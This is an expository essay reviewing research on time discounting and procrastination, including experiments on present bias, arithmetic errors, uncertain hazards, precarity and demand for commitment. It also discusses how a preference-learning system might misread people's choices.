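When a reward's hazard rate is unknown, the discount rate falls with delay, as in the hyperbolic formula. This is because a reward that survives the first month probably has a low hazard rate, so it will probably survive the next few days too.

If k is 0.1 per day, Sozou's model gives the same values as the example of Gabaix and Laibson's noise model. 10 today is worth more than 14 in five days, but the 14 is worth more when both are 30 days further off. The models' predictions differ after those 30 days have passed. In the noise model, most people switch to the 10, which is now immediate. In Sozou's model, a person who finds both rewards still on offer has learned that the hazard is probably low. Their average estimate of it falls from 0.1 to 0.025 per day, so the 14 is now worth 14/1.125 = 12.4, and they wait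 as planned. They would switch only if they ignored this evidence.

Uncertain hazards can therefore explain why answers shift with the delay, but not why people break their plans. Fifteen of Halevy's 117 students fit this description. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, go further and argue that the model predicts the opposite of procrastination, because a person should become more determined to keep to the plan as time passes. (This is true if each reward has its own risk of vanishing. If a single event would remove both, their relative values never change.)

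Children seem to take this kind of risk into account. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children could eat one marshmallow at once or wait up to 15 minutes for a second. They waited 734 seconds on average in the baseline condition, but only 535 and 394 seconds in two conditions where an adult had broken commitments. The risk of dying explains very little of the discounting observed across 53 countries, just 0.13% according to an estimate cited in *Present-Focused Behavior as a Rational Adaptation to Precarity* (Mitra, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025).

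### When waiting brings bad news

Someone waiting for a bus, by contrast, knows it will probably come but not when, and each minute without it may be evidence of a longer wait ahead.

McGuire and Kable (2011), in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, tested how people respond to delays of unknown length. They gave 40 people at a New Jersey shopping mall ten minutes to earn as much as they could. In each round, a light stayed on for an unknown time, and the person received 15 cents when it went out. Before then, the person could take 1 cent instead and start a new round. Each person experienced one of two patterns of delay.

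| | Even delays (20 people) | Mixed delays (20 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of delay | Anything up to 12 seconds, all equally likely | Half under 3.6 seconds, a quarter between 15.9 and 90 seconds |
| Best strategy | Always wait | Give up after about 2 seconds |
| Median willingness to wait, out of 11 seconds | 9.7 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Median earnings, out of about $11.25 | $10.69 | $7.29 |

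With even delays, someone who has waited 8 seconds knows that the money will arrive within 4 more. With mixed delays, someone starting a round has a 50% chance of being paid within 3.6 seconds. If they still haven't been paid by then, they have a 50% chance of waiting at least another 12.3 seconds.

People in the mixed group often started to wait and then gave up. This was the best strategy, although it looks like a failure of self-control, and the experiment contained no special temptation. Several of those who lost money in this group were too patient. *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* applies the same reasoning to people who abandon a long-run goal for something they could have had all along.

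Dasgupta and Maskin combine uncertain timing with the risk of loss. They imagine a blackbird that can watch only one bush while it waits for fruit to ripen. Suppose raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen by day 10, while blackberries are worth 15 and should ripen by day 20. Either crop may ripen early, with a probability of 0.04 for each day before its due date. Crows may eat the fruit first, at a hazard rate of 0.1 a day. If neither crop has ripened and the crows haven't come, the expected values are as follows.

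| Day | Raspberries | Blackberries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 9.1 | 7.8 |

The bird should start by watching the blackberries and switch to the raspberries after day 5. Both crops get closer as time passes, but the chance of early ripening shrinks, and the bird loses more from this with the more valuable crop. This is a real preference reversal, and the bird does better by making it, so it has no reason to commit in advance.

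Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that animals evolved an urge to switch to a smaller, earlier reward because it suits typical situations, where the timing of rewards is uncertain. The same urge can mislead them when the timing is certain. In laboratory experiments with fixed delays, some pigeons chose the larger reward and later switched to the smaller one. Many of these birds eventually learned to peck a key that removed the chance to switch.

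### What else the time could earn

Even a certain reward has a cost if waiting for it uses time that could earn something else. Suppose a person repeatedly spends a time t_out on other activities, earns r_out from them, and then waits a time t for a reward r. To find out what the delayed reward is worth, we look for the immediate reward v that would give them the same earnings per unit of time:

(v + r_out) / t_out = (r + r_out) / (t + t_out)

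Solving for v gives

v = (r − t × r_out/t_out) / (1 + t/t_out)

*The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* shows that someone who maximises their reward rate will appear to discount partly hyperbolically and partly linearly. In the formula for the value of a delayed reward, the numerator subtracts what they could have earned during the wait, and the denominator is hyperbolic, with k = 1/t_out.

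Let t_out be 10 minutes and r_out be 0. Taking 10 at once earns 1 per minute, while waiting 5 minutes for 14 earns 14/15 = 0.93, so the person should take the 10. If both rewards come 30 minutes later, the rates fall to 0.25 and 0.31, so the person should wait for the 14. Noise and uncertain hazards produced the same choices.

This person has no reason to break a plan either. After 30 minutes, waiting another 5 minutes gains 4 and gives up 5 × 0.31 = 1.6 in earnings, so they still wait. They would take the 10 only if they left the first 30 minutes out of the calculation, although they will have to wait those 30 minutes again in every later round.

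Animals often fail to maximise their reward rate in experiments. According to the review *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, the main objection to the theory that animals maximise this rate is that they ignore delays after a reward. One possible reply is that they don't learn about these delays.

Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, tested four monkeys on two tasks. In the first, the monkeys chose between a small drink soon and a larger one up to 6 seconds away. A pause after the drink made every trial equally long, so choosing the larger drink always earned more. The monkeys nevertheless behaved as if a drink lost half its value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds, a much steeper discount than the 10% per second that Gabaix and Laibson report.

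In the second task, a monkey could stay in a "patch" and get a drink after 0.6 seconds, but each drink was smaller than the last. If it left, it got nothing for 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds and then found a full patch. A monkey that discounted steeply would stay too long, because the larger drinks came only after this delay. All four monkeys left much earlier than their discount rates from the first task predicted, and close to the time that maximised their reward rate. When Blanchard and Hayden excluded extreme values, they found that three of the monkeys stayed slightly too long.

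A monkey's discounting on a given day also didn't predict how long it stayed in patches that day. Blanchard and Hayden conclude that the monkeys probably didn't understand the pause in the first task, so their choices were a poor measure of how much they cared about delay. This may not be true of other species. Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019) found that rats showed similar biases in the two kinds of task.

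### Farming with unexpected bills

A long-term plan can also fail because the person runs out of money before it pays off. Mitra and colleagues simulated someone whose reward grows with the length of the plan, but who gets nothing if unexpected expenses use up their budget first. When these shocks had a 5% chance at each step, the best plan was the longest available, 1,000 steps. When the chance was 30%, the best length fell to about 270 steps for someone with a small budget and 570 for someone with a larger one.

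They then tested real people in a farming game where players planted 40 plots with apples, rice or teak. Apples and rice paid quickly, while teak took six rounds to grow but earned the most if shocks were rare. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations.

| Condition | Players | Change in teak planting | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First study: unpredictable shocks | 69 | Fell after shocks | 0.24 |
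| Second study: no shocks | 19 | Rose during the game | 0.86 |
| Third study: unpredictable shocks | 28 | Fell after shocks | 0.54 |
| Third study: predictable shocks | 30 | No clear change | 0.14 |

The first study is weak evidence by itself, since its data were only 1.8 times as likely if shocks mattered as if they didn't. In the third study, the two groups differed by 0.75 standard deviations, and this difference was 12.9 times as likely if shocks mattered as if they didn't.

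However, the third study may overstate the importance of predictability. Mitra and colleagues compared the six rounds before a shock with the six rounds after it. The predictable shocks came every six rounds, so both periods covered a full cycle. If players planted less teak for a round or two after every shock and then recovered, this comparison would show no change.

The players were also volunteers recruited largely on campuses, and all had limited budgets. The studies therefore show that people can shorten their plans in response to shocks, but they don't measure how much of poor people's impatience comes from this response. Players seemed to plant more teak again once conditions calmed, but the evidence for this was weak.

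### Starting late on purpose

Some people say they put work off because they are more efficient under pressure. *Modeling procrastination as rational metareasoning about task effort* (Jagga, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2021) presents a model in which putting work off for this reason can be sensible.

1. A task consists of ten decisions. For each one, the person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, and a higher threshold means slower but more accurate work.
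2. If the evidence is weak, extra time helps little. In one simulation, doubling the time reduced the error rate only from 40% to 35%. With strong evidence, 25% more time more than halved it.
3. The person therefore prefers a low threshold for tasks with weak evidence.
4. Their actual threshold starts high and falls as the deadline gets closer. They become likely to start when it has fallen to about the level they prefer.

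Someone writing a report with no clear structure would therefore start late, work fast and make more mistakes. But this explanation depends heavily on the fourth step. If quick, rough decisions are best, the person could make them on Monday and have the rest of the week free. In the model, they wait only because they can't lower their threshold without a deadline. This assumed inability is a limit on self-control or attention, so the model belongs partly to the constraint reading.

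To test whether difficult decisions encourage procrastination, Jagga and colleagues had 36 students search small and large grids for a hidden reward. In easy grids, students could use nearby numbers to tell which way to go, while in hard grids those numbers helped little. After each search, the students rated how likely they would be to procrastinate on such a task. The evidence that hard decisions raised these ratings was much stronger (odds of about 25,000 to 1) than the evidence that larger grids did (4.6 to 1). Students who paused to think more often on their second try at a type of grid also tended to raise their rating.

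However, nobody in the experiment postponed anything. The students may simply have found the hard grids more frustrating, and people could put off frustrating work for any of the reasons in the earlier sections.

### Which postponements make sense

These accounts explain some delays well. A person may put off the report because the client might cancel it, or because they need tonight's paid shift to cover a sudden bill. They may also stop working on a proposal after weeks without a reply, since a reply becomes less likely as the weeks pass. Waiting for an evening when the work is easier can be worthwhile too.

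Uncertain hazards and lost time don't explain why someone who plans every evening to write a report the next day keeps putting it off, when the client certainly wants it, nothing new has happened and the next day will be no easier. Dasgupta and Maskin's bird, by contrast, changes its plan because the fruit has failed to ripen early, and McGuire and Kable's participants give up because they learn something from the delay itself. Dasgupta and Maskin also apply their result to tax returns, but this is less convincing, because people rarely wait to see whether a tax return will get done early by itself.

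Regret is also difficult to explain. Someone who takes a sensible risk may be sorry if it turns out badly, but unlike a procrastinator in Steel's definition, they don't expect to be worse off. Jagga and colleagues criticise discounting models for not explaining the guilt and anxiety that procrastinators feel. Their own model has the same problem, since a person who starts late because it is efficient has little to feel guilty about.

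### Mistaking precarity for bias

Suppose a person refuses to lock away 100 for a year in return for 120. They face a 30% chance of an unexpected bill, which would cost them an extra 80 in fees and lost work if they couldn't pay it on time. Locking the money away would earn them 20 but cost them 0.3 × 80 = 24 on average, so they are right to refuse.

A value learner that left out the bill would infer that they give next year less than 100/120 = 83% of the weight they give today. If it treated this as present bias, it might encourage them to choose an account with a penalty for early withdrawal, which would make the bill harder to pay. If they refused the account because they needed access to the money, it might conclude that they were naive about their bias.

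The learner would do better to reduce the risk. If an emergency fund cut the chance of the extra cost to 5%, locking the money away would cost only 4 on average, and the same person would have good reason to accept. Mitra and colleagues expect cash transfers and free healthcare to make people less focused on the present, because these protect against unexpected expenses. They expect less from debt relief and small loans, though they tested none of these policies.

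A learner can also make people impatient by being unreliable. If it promises someone a free evening on Friday in return for working tonight, and then fills Friday with other tasks, that person has good reason to turn down the next such offer and watch a film that night instead.

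## Experiments that separate mistakes from motives

A preference for the present, limited self-control, a noisy view of the future and a sensible response to risk can all lead someone to postpone writing a report. To separate these explanations, researchers change something that should matter under some of them but not others. For instance, they can add a front-end delay, which moves both rewards later by the same amount, or keep the arithmetic of a choice but remove the waiting.

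| Explanation | Both rewards come later | Offer of commitment | More time to think | Better information | Same arithmetic, no waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference for the present (β) | More patient | Accepts if they foresee the bias | No change | Matters only if they are naive | No hyperbolic shape |
| Limited self-control | More patient | Accepts, even if they would have resisted | Little change | Little change | No hyperbolic shape |
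| Noisy view of the future | More patient | Declines | More patient | More patient | No hyperbolic shape |
| Mistakes in arithmetic | No change | Declines | Fewer mistakes | Fewer mistakes | Same hyperbolic shape |
| Too much optimism about free time | Plans more work than they will do | Declines | Unclear | More realistic plans | No hyperbolic shape |
| Sensible response to risk | More patient if the risk is unknown | Declines | No change | Depends on the news | No hyperbolic shape |

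A front-end delay makes people more patient under four of the six explanations, so this kind of reversal alone can't show that someone has a taste for the present. Arithmetic mistakes are easier to isolate because an experiment can pay people immediately, which rules out impatience as an explanation.

### The same arithmetic without the waiting

Someone might work out what $50 in a year is worth today by taking a little off for each month of waiting. Enke and colleagues tested how well people do this kind of calculation without the wait. They gave 500 people "mirrors" of delayed payments, such as $50 reduced by 4% 12 times in a row and paid immediately. This mirror is worth 50 × 0.96^12 = $30.64, so valuing it at any other amount is a mistake that can cost people money.

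People valued each mirror by working through a list of choices between it and a plain sum of money, which fell by $2 on each line. They also answered 18 matching questions about delayed payments, in which a month of waiting replaced each 4% step. The mirrors could pay real money, while the delayed payments, some of them seven years away, were hypothetical.

The hyperbolic shape appeared in both the delay questions and the mirrors. In the delay questions, the annual discount rate implied by people's answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of waiting. In the mirrors, where it should have stayed constant, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 extra steps, or 86% as much. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the mirrors, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 and a β of 0.85. A value learner using the same formula would infer that these people were present-biased,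 even though no payment in the mirrors was delayed.

Enke and colleagues attribute this to people responding too weakly to the length of a delay. For example, someone might treat any number of steps as if it were halfway between the true number and 12.

| Steps | Correct value of $100 | This person's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $96 | $77 |
| 12 | $61 | $61 |
| 24 | $38 | $48 |
| 84 | $3 | $14 |

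They subtract far too much for one step and far too little for 84, so they look very impatient at first and patient later. They also value 12 steps at $48 when they work through them in two lots of six, because they treat each lot as nine steps. Enke and colleagues also found this kind of inconsistency, and it was just as strong in the mirrors as in the delays.

People's answers about mirrors were correlated with their answers about delays, with a coefficient of 0.34 after allowing for differences between the questions. This is roughly the correlation earlier researchers found when people answered the same delay questions several months apart. Some of it may come from the format, since a person who tends to switch near the middle of any list would do so in both tasks.

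In another version, 645 people also said how sure they were of their answers about delays. The implied annual discount rate for a seven-year delay was less than a quarter of the one-month rate when people were unsure, and about half of it when they were certain. Enke and colleagues describe the confident people as nearly exponential, which is somewhat overstated because an exponential discounter's rate would not fall at all. Among answers that were both certain and consistent when the question was repeated, the decline was only 10% as steep as among the rest, so they attribute at least 90% of declining impatience to mistakes. This comparison could overstate the share, because people who are sure of their answers may also feel differently about waiting.

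Enke and colleagues therefore made the questions harder. They wrote $40 as "(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12", or wrote the dates in a similar way, and gave people 25 seconds to answer. People became less sure of their choices, which were also less consistent and more hyperbolic. Together with the mirror results, this is strong evidence that most of the hyperbolic shape in choices about money comes from difficulty with the calculation.

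It is also evidence against part of Gabaix and Laibson's account, in which the noise comes from imagining distant events. A mirror contains no distant event, so the difficulty must lie partly in combining the numbers. However, the mirrors don't show that people would have thought getting the sum right was worth the effort.

### Choosing without calculating

People may not be attempting a calculation at all. Rubinstein (2003), in *“Economics and Psychology”?*, proposed that they often compare options by similarity instead.

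1. They check whether one option is both larger and sooner, and if so take it.
2. Otherwise, they look for a feature on which the options are nearly alike, ignore it, and decide by the other feature.
3. If this doesn't settle the matter, they use some other rule.

Ten years and eleven years seem alike, so a person choosing between them chooses the larger amount. When the choice is between today and a year from now, the difference in delay is noticeable, and the person has to weigh the amount against the wait. Judging delays by similarity produces the usual pattern of impatience now and patience later, but it also predicts choices that no form of hyperbolic discounting allows. In 2002 Rubinstein asked each of 456 students one of two questions.

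| Choice | Students who waited |
| --- | --- |
| $467.00 in June 2004 or $607.07 a year later | 55% |
| $467.00 on June 16, 2005 or $467.39 the next day | 46% |

Hyperbolic discounters are more impatient about delays that come sooner, so one who won't wait a day for 39 cents in 2005 should want at least that much for each earlier day of waiting. Over a year, that comes to at least 365 × $0.39 = $142.35, more than the $140.07 on offer. So anyone who waits in the first question should also wait in the second, and the second should have the higher share of students who wait. Rubinstein's explanation is that students saw $467.00 and $467.39 as the same amount and took the earlier date.

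The gap is only nine percentage points, and Rubinstein puts the probability that random choices would produce such a result at about 3%. In another experiment, 54% of students preferred $997 in November to $1,000 in December, but only 34% preferred four payments of $997 to four payments of $1,000 that each came a month later. A hyperbolic discounter who gives up $3 to bring the last payment forward should also be willing to give up $3 to bring each of the others forward. Of the 81 students who answered both questions, 19 broke this rule and 6 made the opposite pair of choices.

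This is reasonable evidence that the hyperbolic formula doesn't describe how people decide. It is weaker evidence that they decide by similarity, because Rubinstein doesn't say in advance which amounts count as similar. He suggests that students saw $997 and $1,000 as similar when there was one payment, but less so when there were four.

### What a front-end delay leaves over

The person who treats one step as six and a half makes the same mistake about a month starting today and a month starting next spring. A front-end delay doesn't change the length of the interval, so this mistake cancels out when the two choices are compared.

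Enke and colleagues moved both payments four to six months later. In the main questions about delays, the implied annual discount rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, as expected if people give the present extra weight. In the mirrors, it rose by 3.8 points. The effect also appeared when people chose between real food-delivery vouchers, and it was no larger among people who were unsure of their answers. Something other than poor arithmetic therefore seems to make people more impatient about the present, though the effect is much smaller than the hyperbolic shape suggests.

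Rubinstein's shortcut could also produce a reversal here, because "in 30 days" and "in 31 days" look more alike than "today" and "tomorrow" do. But the same should be true of 30 and 31 steps, and the mirrors showed the opposite effect, so similarity is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Present bias in work and in money

People can receive money today and enjoy it later, but they have to do tonight's work tonight. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) therefore measured present bias for both money and work in the same people.

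Students at Berkeley earned $100 for completing a seven-week study, and the analysis covered 80 of them. In week 1, they divided dull tasks between week 2 and week 3. Each task took a little under a minute and involved either copying blurry Greek letters or clearing four rows in a game of Tetris. Doing one more task in week 2 saved between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks in week 3, depending on the choice. In week 2, with that week's tasks due the same day, the students made the same choices again. One choice from either week was then picked at random, and they had to carry it out.

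On average, the students assigned 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they chose in advance, but only 24.1 when the day came. This 9% drop corresponds to a β of 0.89. For cash they could collect on the spot, β was 0.97, and it was 0.99 when the comparison used only three-week delays.

Arithmetic mistakes can't easily explain the drop, since the sums were the same in both weeks. Augenblick and colleagues also considered several other explanations.

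- The students might have run out of time, but on average they chose with about eight hours left before the deadline.
- They might have found the work harder than they expected. But they did ten tasks of each kind before every set of choices, and present bias remained when Augenblick and colleagues estimated the cost of effort separately for each week.
- They might have chosen carelessly, but those who put work off in the first half of the study were more likely to do so in the second.

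This is fairly strong evidence for a motive, either a preference for the present or limited self-control. It also shows that measuring someone's present bias with money can be misleading. The correlation between students' β for money and their β for work was −0.05, so a value learner that watched these students handle cash would have learned almost nothing about how they postpone work.

People may still show present bias over money if it arrives fast enough. In *How Soon Is Now?*, Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020) had 494 people in Kenya divide money between earlier and later dates, and sent the payments to their phones. Some received same-day payments right after the session, and others at the end of the business day. With immediate payment, β was between 0.90 and 0.92, but with end-of-day payment the researchers found no evidence of present bias.

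A wait of a few hours does not change the arithmetic and barely changes how well people can picture the future, so the result supports a motive specific to the immediate present. However, a dislike of risk could produce the same result, because money promised for this evening is less certain than money already on someone's phone. It is also unclear why the Berkeley students, who could collect cash in the laboratory, showed so little present bias. People who are short of cash are more likely to spend a payment the same day, which might account for some of the difference.

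### When the choice is certain to count

In most of these experiments, participants make many choices, but only one, picked at random, takes effect. A student who decides to skip tonight's work may therefore have only a small chance of skipping it.

Some older evidence suggests that present bias depends partly on whether the payments are certain. In a hypothetical choice that Keren and Roelofsma gave people in 1995, 82% preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks, but only 37% preferred the $50 when both payments were delayed by another 26 weeks. When each payment had only a 50% chance of arriving, the shares were 39% and 33%, so most of the added preference for immediate payment disappeared.

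In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) tested this with real work. On a Monday, online workers divided 360 short counting tasks between that Wednesday and the Wednesday after. On the first Wednesday they chose again. Reddinger analysed the choices of the 180 who finished. Some workers had the usual design, in which they chose at five exchange rates on each day, so each choice had a one in ten chance of counting. Others knew in advance which exchange rate would count, or learned before choosing on Wednesday whether Monday's or Wednesday's choice would count, or both.

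| | Exchange rate uncertain | Exchange rate known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day uncertain | β = 0.90 | β = 0.34 |
| Day known | β = 0.78 | β = 0.28 |

Workers who knew their choice would decide that day's workload gave the following week just over a quarter of the weight they gave the present. The usual design produced nearly the same present-bias parameter, β, as Augenblick and colleagues had found.

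The estimate of 0.28 is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.19, so the true value could plausibly be as high as about 0.65. It is based on two choices per worker and uses an estimate of how much workers dislike effort from the group with the usual design. Knowing the exchange rate also accounted for nearly all of the increase in present bias. The groups with β of 0.34 and 0.28 did not differ significantly, although the first had only a one in two chance that Wednesday's choice would count. So the experiment shows that present bias is much stronger when a choice is likely to matter, but it does not show that complete certainty has a special effect.

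(Putting work off was also a bargain at the exchange rate in question. Reddinger writes that it meant 25% more work, but by the formula in the paper, someone who left all 360 tasks for the second week had to do only 360/1.25 = 288. This doesn't explain the result, because the same bargain was available on Monday.)

A fixed β doesn't predict this, because a one in ten chance that a choice will count should reduce the value of tonight's leisure and the burden of next week's work in the same proportion. The result fits better with Fudenberg and Levine's idea that each further bit of self-control takes more effort than the last, because a small chance of an easy evening would then take very little willpower to turn down. Alternatively, people may give less thought to choices that probably won't matter.

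### Do people see it coming?

None of these estimates shows whether people foresee their own bias. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*. Over three days, participants in an online study chose how many typing tasks to do at various wages, both for the same day and for later days. They also predicted some of the choices they would make on those later days. They received all their pay on the third day, so Cerrone and colleagues could separate the effect of immediate work from the effect of immediate money.

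People chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a later day, and predicted they would choose 10% fewer. β for work was between 0.70 and 0.79, while people believed it would be between 0.80 and 0.88. For money, the average β was not significantly different from 1, and about as many people leaned towards the present as away from it. Roughly three-quarters of participants correctly predicted the direction of their bias.

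Most people therefore seem to be partially naive, as in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model. They have a motive to put work off, and they misjudge how strong it will be. The finding that they misjudge it is less secure, because an accurate prediction earned only 20p, and only if a random draw picked it. Cerrone and colleagues kept the reward small on purpose, since a large one would have given people a reason to stick to their predictions. They also show that earlier studies probably overstated how aware people are of their own bias, because those studies assumed that people are equally biased about work and money.

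| Experiment | What people chose | Estimated β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enke and colleagues | Mirrors, with no waiting | 0.85 |
| Augenblick and colleagues | Money | 0.97 |
| Augenblick and colleagues | Work | 0.89 |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Money that arrived immediately | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Reddinger | Work, with a one in ten chance that the choice counted | 0.90 |
| Reddinger | Work, when the choice was certain to count | 0.28 |
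| Cerrone and colleagues | Work | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Cerrone and colleagues | Money | 0.95 to 1.09 |

The mirrors, which involve no waiting, give a lower β than some of the experiments with real work, so we can't tell from β alone whether someone is present-biased or bad at arithmetic. The interpretation depends on whether β was estimated from the overall shape of the discounting or from the same choice at two dates. Reddinger also reports average values of β for work from two surveys. In the survey by Imai, Rutter and Camerer, the average was between 0.90 and 0.99 after correcting for bias in the research. In the other, which included Reddinger's own data, it was 0.82.

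### Optimism about free time

People can also put work off because they expected a freer evening than they got. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, compared this explanation with naive present bias. Both predict that people will plan to work on Monday evening and then move the work to Wednesday, but the two explanations predict different reactions to a reminder.

- A naive present-biased person learns from the reminder that their later self is less reliable than they thought. They may want more commitment, but they will plan and postpone as before, because their preferences haven't changed.
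- An over-optimistic person learns that Monday evenings are busier than they thought. They will plan less work for Monday, and so postpone less.

The experiment lasted two weeks and included 209 students. On Monday morning they divided ten tasks, each lasting a little over a minute, between Monday and Wednesday evening. On Monday evening they could change the split. At the start of the second week, about half of them received a neutral report on whether they had moved any tasks the week before and how their bedtimes compared with their predictions.

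Without the reminder, students put off an extra third of a task in the second week for each task they had put off in the first. With the reminder, this link disappeared. The reminder also raised demand for commitment among students who had put work off. The results therefore support both explanations and are good evidence against the view that present bias alone makes people change their plans.

The students seem to have planned more realistically rather than worked harder. Much of the estimated effect came from planning fewer tasks for Monday, though this estimate was imprecise. If a value learner sent such reminders, they might reduce broken plans without increasing the work done on Monday.

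Breig and colleagues also estimated how common each explanation is. Among reminded students who had moved tasks in the first week, they classified 39% as over-optimistic, 25% as present-biased, 21% as both and 15% as neither. I wouldn't put much weight on these figures. Only about 30% of all the students had moved any tasks, so the percentages probably describe around 30 people. The researchers also classified each student by comparing them with only one similar student who got no reminder, once on work and once on commitment. If each comparison were a coin toss, a quarter of the students would land in each group, which is not very far from the reported percentages.

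Half of the students who moved tasks in the first week brought them forward instead of putting them off, so the group showed almost no procrastination overall. Students were more clearly optimistic about their bedtimes, going to bed an average of 38 minutes later than they had predicted. The reminder made them 13 percentage points less likely to stay up past their predicted bedtime in the second week.

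### What demand for commitment shows

People have a reason to pay for restrictions on their own later choices only if they favor the present or have limited self-control, so demand for commitment should help separate motives from mistakes.

In the fourth week, Augenblick and colleagues let the students decide whether their advance choices or their later ones would have a 90% chance of counting. When commitment was free, 59% committed to their advance choices. These students had been more present-biased in the earlier weeks, with a β for work of 0.84, compared with 0.97 for the others. This link is the study's best evidence that the drop in work came from a conflict that some students knew about. A simpler test, which only divided students into present-biased and not, showed no link until Augenblick and colleagues added data from the later weeks.

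Demand for commitment was weak. Only 9% of the students would pay 25 cents for it, and 10% would pay 25 cents to avoid it. When it was free, 47 of the 80 students took it, which could easily have happened if they had chosen at random.

The form of payment may explain part of this. Breig and colleagues had students do extra tasks for commitment instead of paying money, and 28% were willing to do at least one in the first week. They estimate that a task was worth 22 to 29 cents, so this is about three times the share who would pay a similar price in the earlier study. But 22% would do an extra task to stay flexible. Some students may have wanted restrictions while others wanted freedom, or many may have been unsure and chosen almost at random.

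In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) tested whether people misjudge commitment contracts, using a gym attendance experiment with 1,248 people. The contracts restricted people's choices or charged them penalties, and offered no financial gain. Making people more aware of their lack of self-control reduced demand for the contracts, but it should have raised demand if people wanted them because they foresaw that problem. Carrera and colleagues conclude that people can take up commitment because they misjudge the contract, and not only because they understand themselves. For a value learner, accepting a commitment is therefore much weaker evidence of a self-control problem than the theory suggests.

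This seems to conflict with Breig and colleagues' finding that reminders raised demand for commitment among students who had put work off. Both findings can hold if some people underestimate how much commitment would help them, while others sign contracts that don't suit them. Better information would then raise demand in the first group and lower it in the second.

People may refuse commitment because they are naive or want to stay flexible, so refusal is weak evidence against a motive. In some settings, people do pay for commitment. Breig and colleagues mention that Schilbach found high demand for it among people who wanted to drink less alcohol, and that Casaburi and Macchiavello found demand for costly commitment in the Kenyan dairy sector.

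Some evidence points to limited willpower, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, rather than conflicting selves. Cerrone and colleagues cite an experiment by Toussaert in which participants who thought resisting temptation would take effort could choose a smaller menu even though they expected to resist.

### More time to think

Someone with a noisy view of the future should become more patient when given longer to picture it. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2022), in *Waiting to Choose*, tested this by telling people about their options and then making them wait before choosing. The sooner reward is still immediate after the wait, so a present-biased person should want it just as much as before.

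In several experiments, including a field study in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, people who had to wait before deciding made choices that were substantially less short-sighted. Imas and colleagues show in an appendix that a simplified version of Gabaix and Laibson's model can predict how thinking time affects these choices. Exponential discounting and present bias can't explain the effect.

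Waiting periods also worked better than having people plan for future dates. Planning ahead removes the immediate reward, so it should have helped more if β were the main cause of impatience. This is good evidence that limited foresight is an important part of impatience, at least in these choices. Temptation could still play a role, because a reward may become less tempting as its novelty wears off.

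A value learner could run a similar test. It could mention that night's film and the unfinished report at breakfast on some days and only after dinner on others, always asking the person to choose between them in the evening. If the person works on the report more often after a day's notice, their last-minute choices understate how much they care about it.

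## What choices alone can reveal about present bias

Experimenters can change when a reward arrives, add a reminder or remove the wait, but a value learner often has only a record of when someone did things and which plans they changed. To see the most it could learn from such a record, suppose it has watched someone face the same deadline so often that it knows their exact chance of finishing on each day. Economists call a quantity identified if ideal data of a given kind would determine its value. If β isn't identified even here, more data of the same kind won't help.

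### A rush before the deadline

In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) consider a person who has to do a task once before a deadline.

1. Each day, the person finds out how unpleasant the task would be that day. This cost varies at random, but always with the same probabilities.
2. They do the task or wait for the next day's cost.
3. If they miss the deadline, they pay a penalty.

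The learner sees when the person does the task, but not the costs. Waiting can be sensible because the cost may be lower tomorrow, and the value of that chance is called the option value of waiting. As the deadline approaches, fewer chances of a low cost remain, so the person becomes willing to accept a higher one. The probability that someone who hasn't yet done the task does it on a given day therefore never falls from one day to the next. Heidhues and Strack prove this for every β and δ, and for any degree of naivety.

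A rush before a deadline is therefore not a sign of present bias, although researchers have used it as one. Brown and Previtero, for example, classified people who chose a health plan close to the deadline as procrastinators.

Heidhues and Strack's main result goes in the other direction. Take any pattern in which the chance of finishing never falls from one day to the next. For any β and δ, some set of costs would lead a sophisticated person to produce exactly that pattern, and another set would lead a fully naive person to do so. (They don't prove this for partially naive people, and in the naive case δ has to be at least slightly below 1.)

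### How costs can hide β

For example, suppose someone has two evenings to write a report and faces a penalty of 10 the day after if they miss the deadline. Half of all evenings are easy, a quarter are hard and a quarter are very hard. Let δ be 1.

| | Easy | Hard | Very hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of writing if β = 1 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Cost of writing if β = 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| What both do on the first evening | Write | Wait | Wait |
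| What both do on the last evening | Write | Write | Miss the deadline |

On the last evening, the time-consistent person writes if the cost is below 10, and the present-biased person writes if it is below 5. On the first evening, the consistent person expects waiting to cost ½ × 2 + ¼ × 8 + ¼ × 10 = 5.5, so they write only if the evening is easy. A sophisticated person with β = 0.5 expects waiting to cost ½ × 1 + ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 10 = 4. They discount this to 2, so they also write only if the evening is easy. A naive person with the same β wrongly expects to write even on a very hard last evening, so they count the cost of waiting as 1.5, but they make the same choices.

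All three people write with a probability of one half on the first evening and, if they waited, three quarters on the last. But a consistent person who misses the deadline accepts a penalty of 10 to avoid 12 units of effort, which is sensible, while the present-biased person accepts the same penalty to avoid only 6. A learner with only the record couldn't tell which of them might need help.

Halving the costs was enough here, but with more days, any change in the costs also changes what the person will accept on every earlier day. For a sophisticated person, Heidhues and Strack therefore work backwards from the record. For each day, they set one possible cost equal to the most the person would accept that day, and give it a probability equal to the rise in the completion rate from that day to the next. This gives a set of linear equations that they can solve whatever the values of β and δ.

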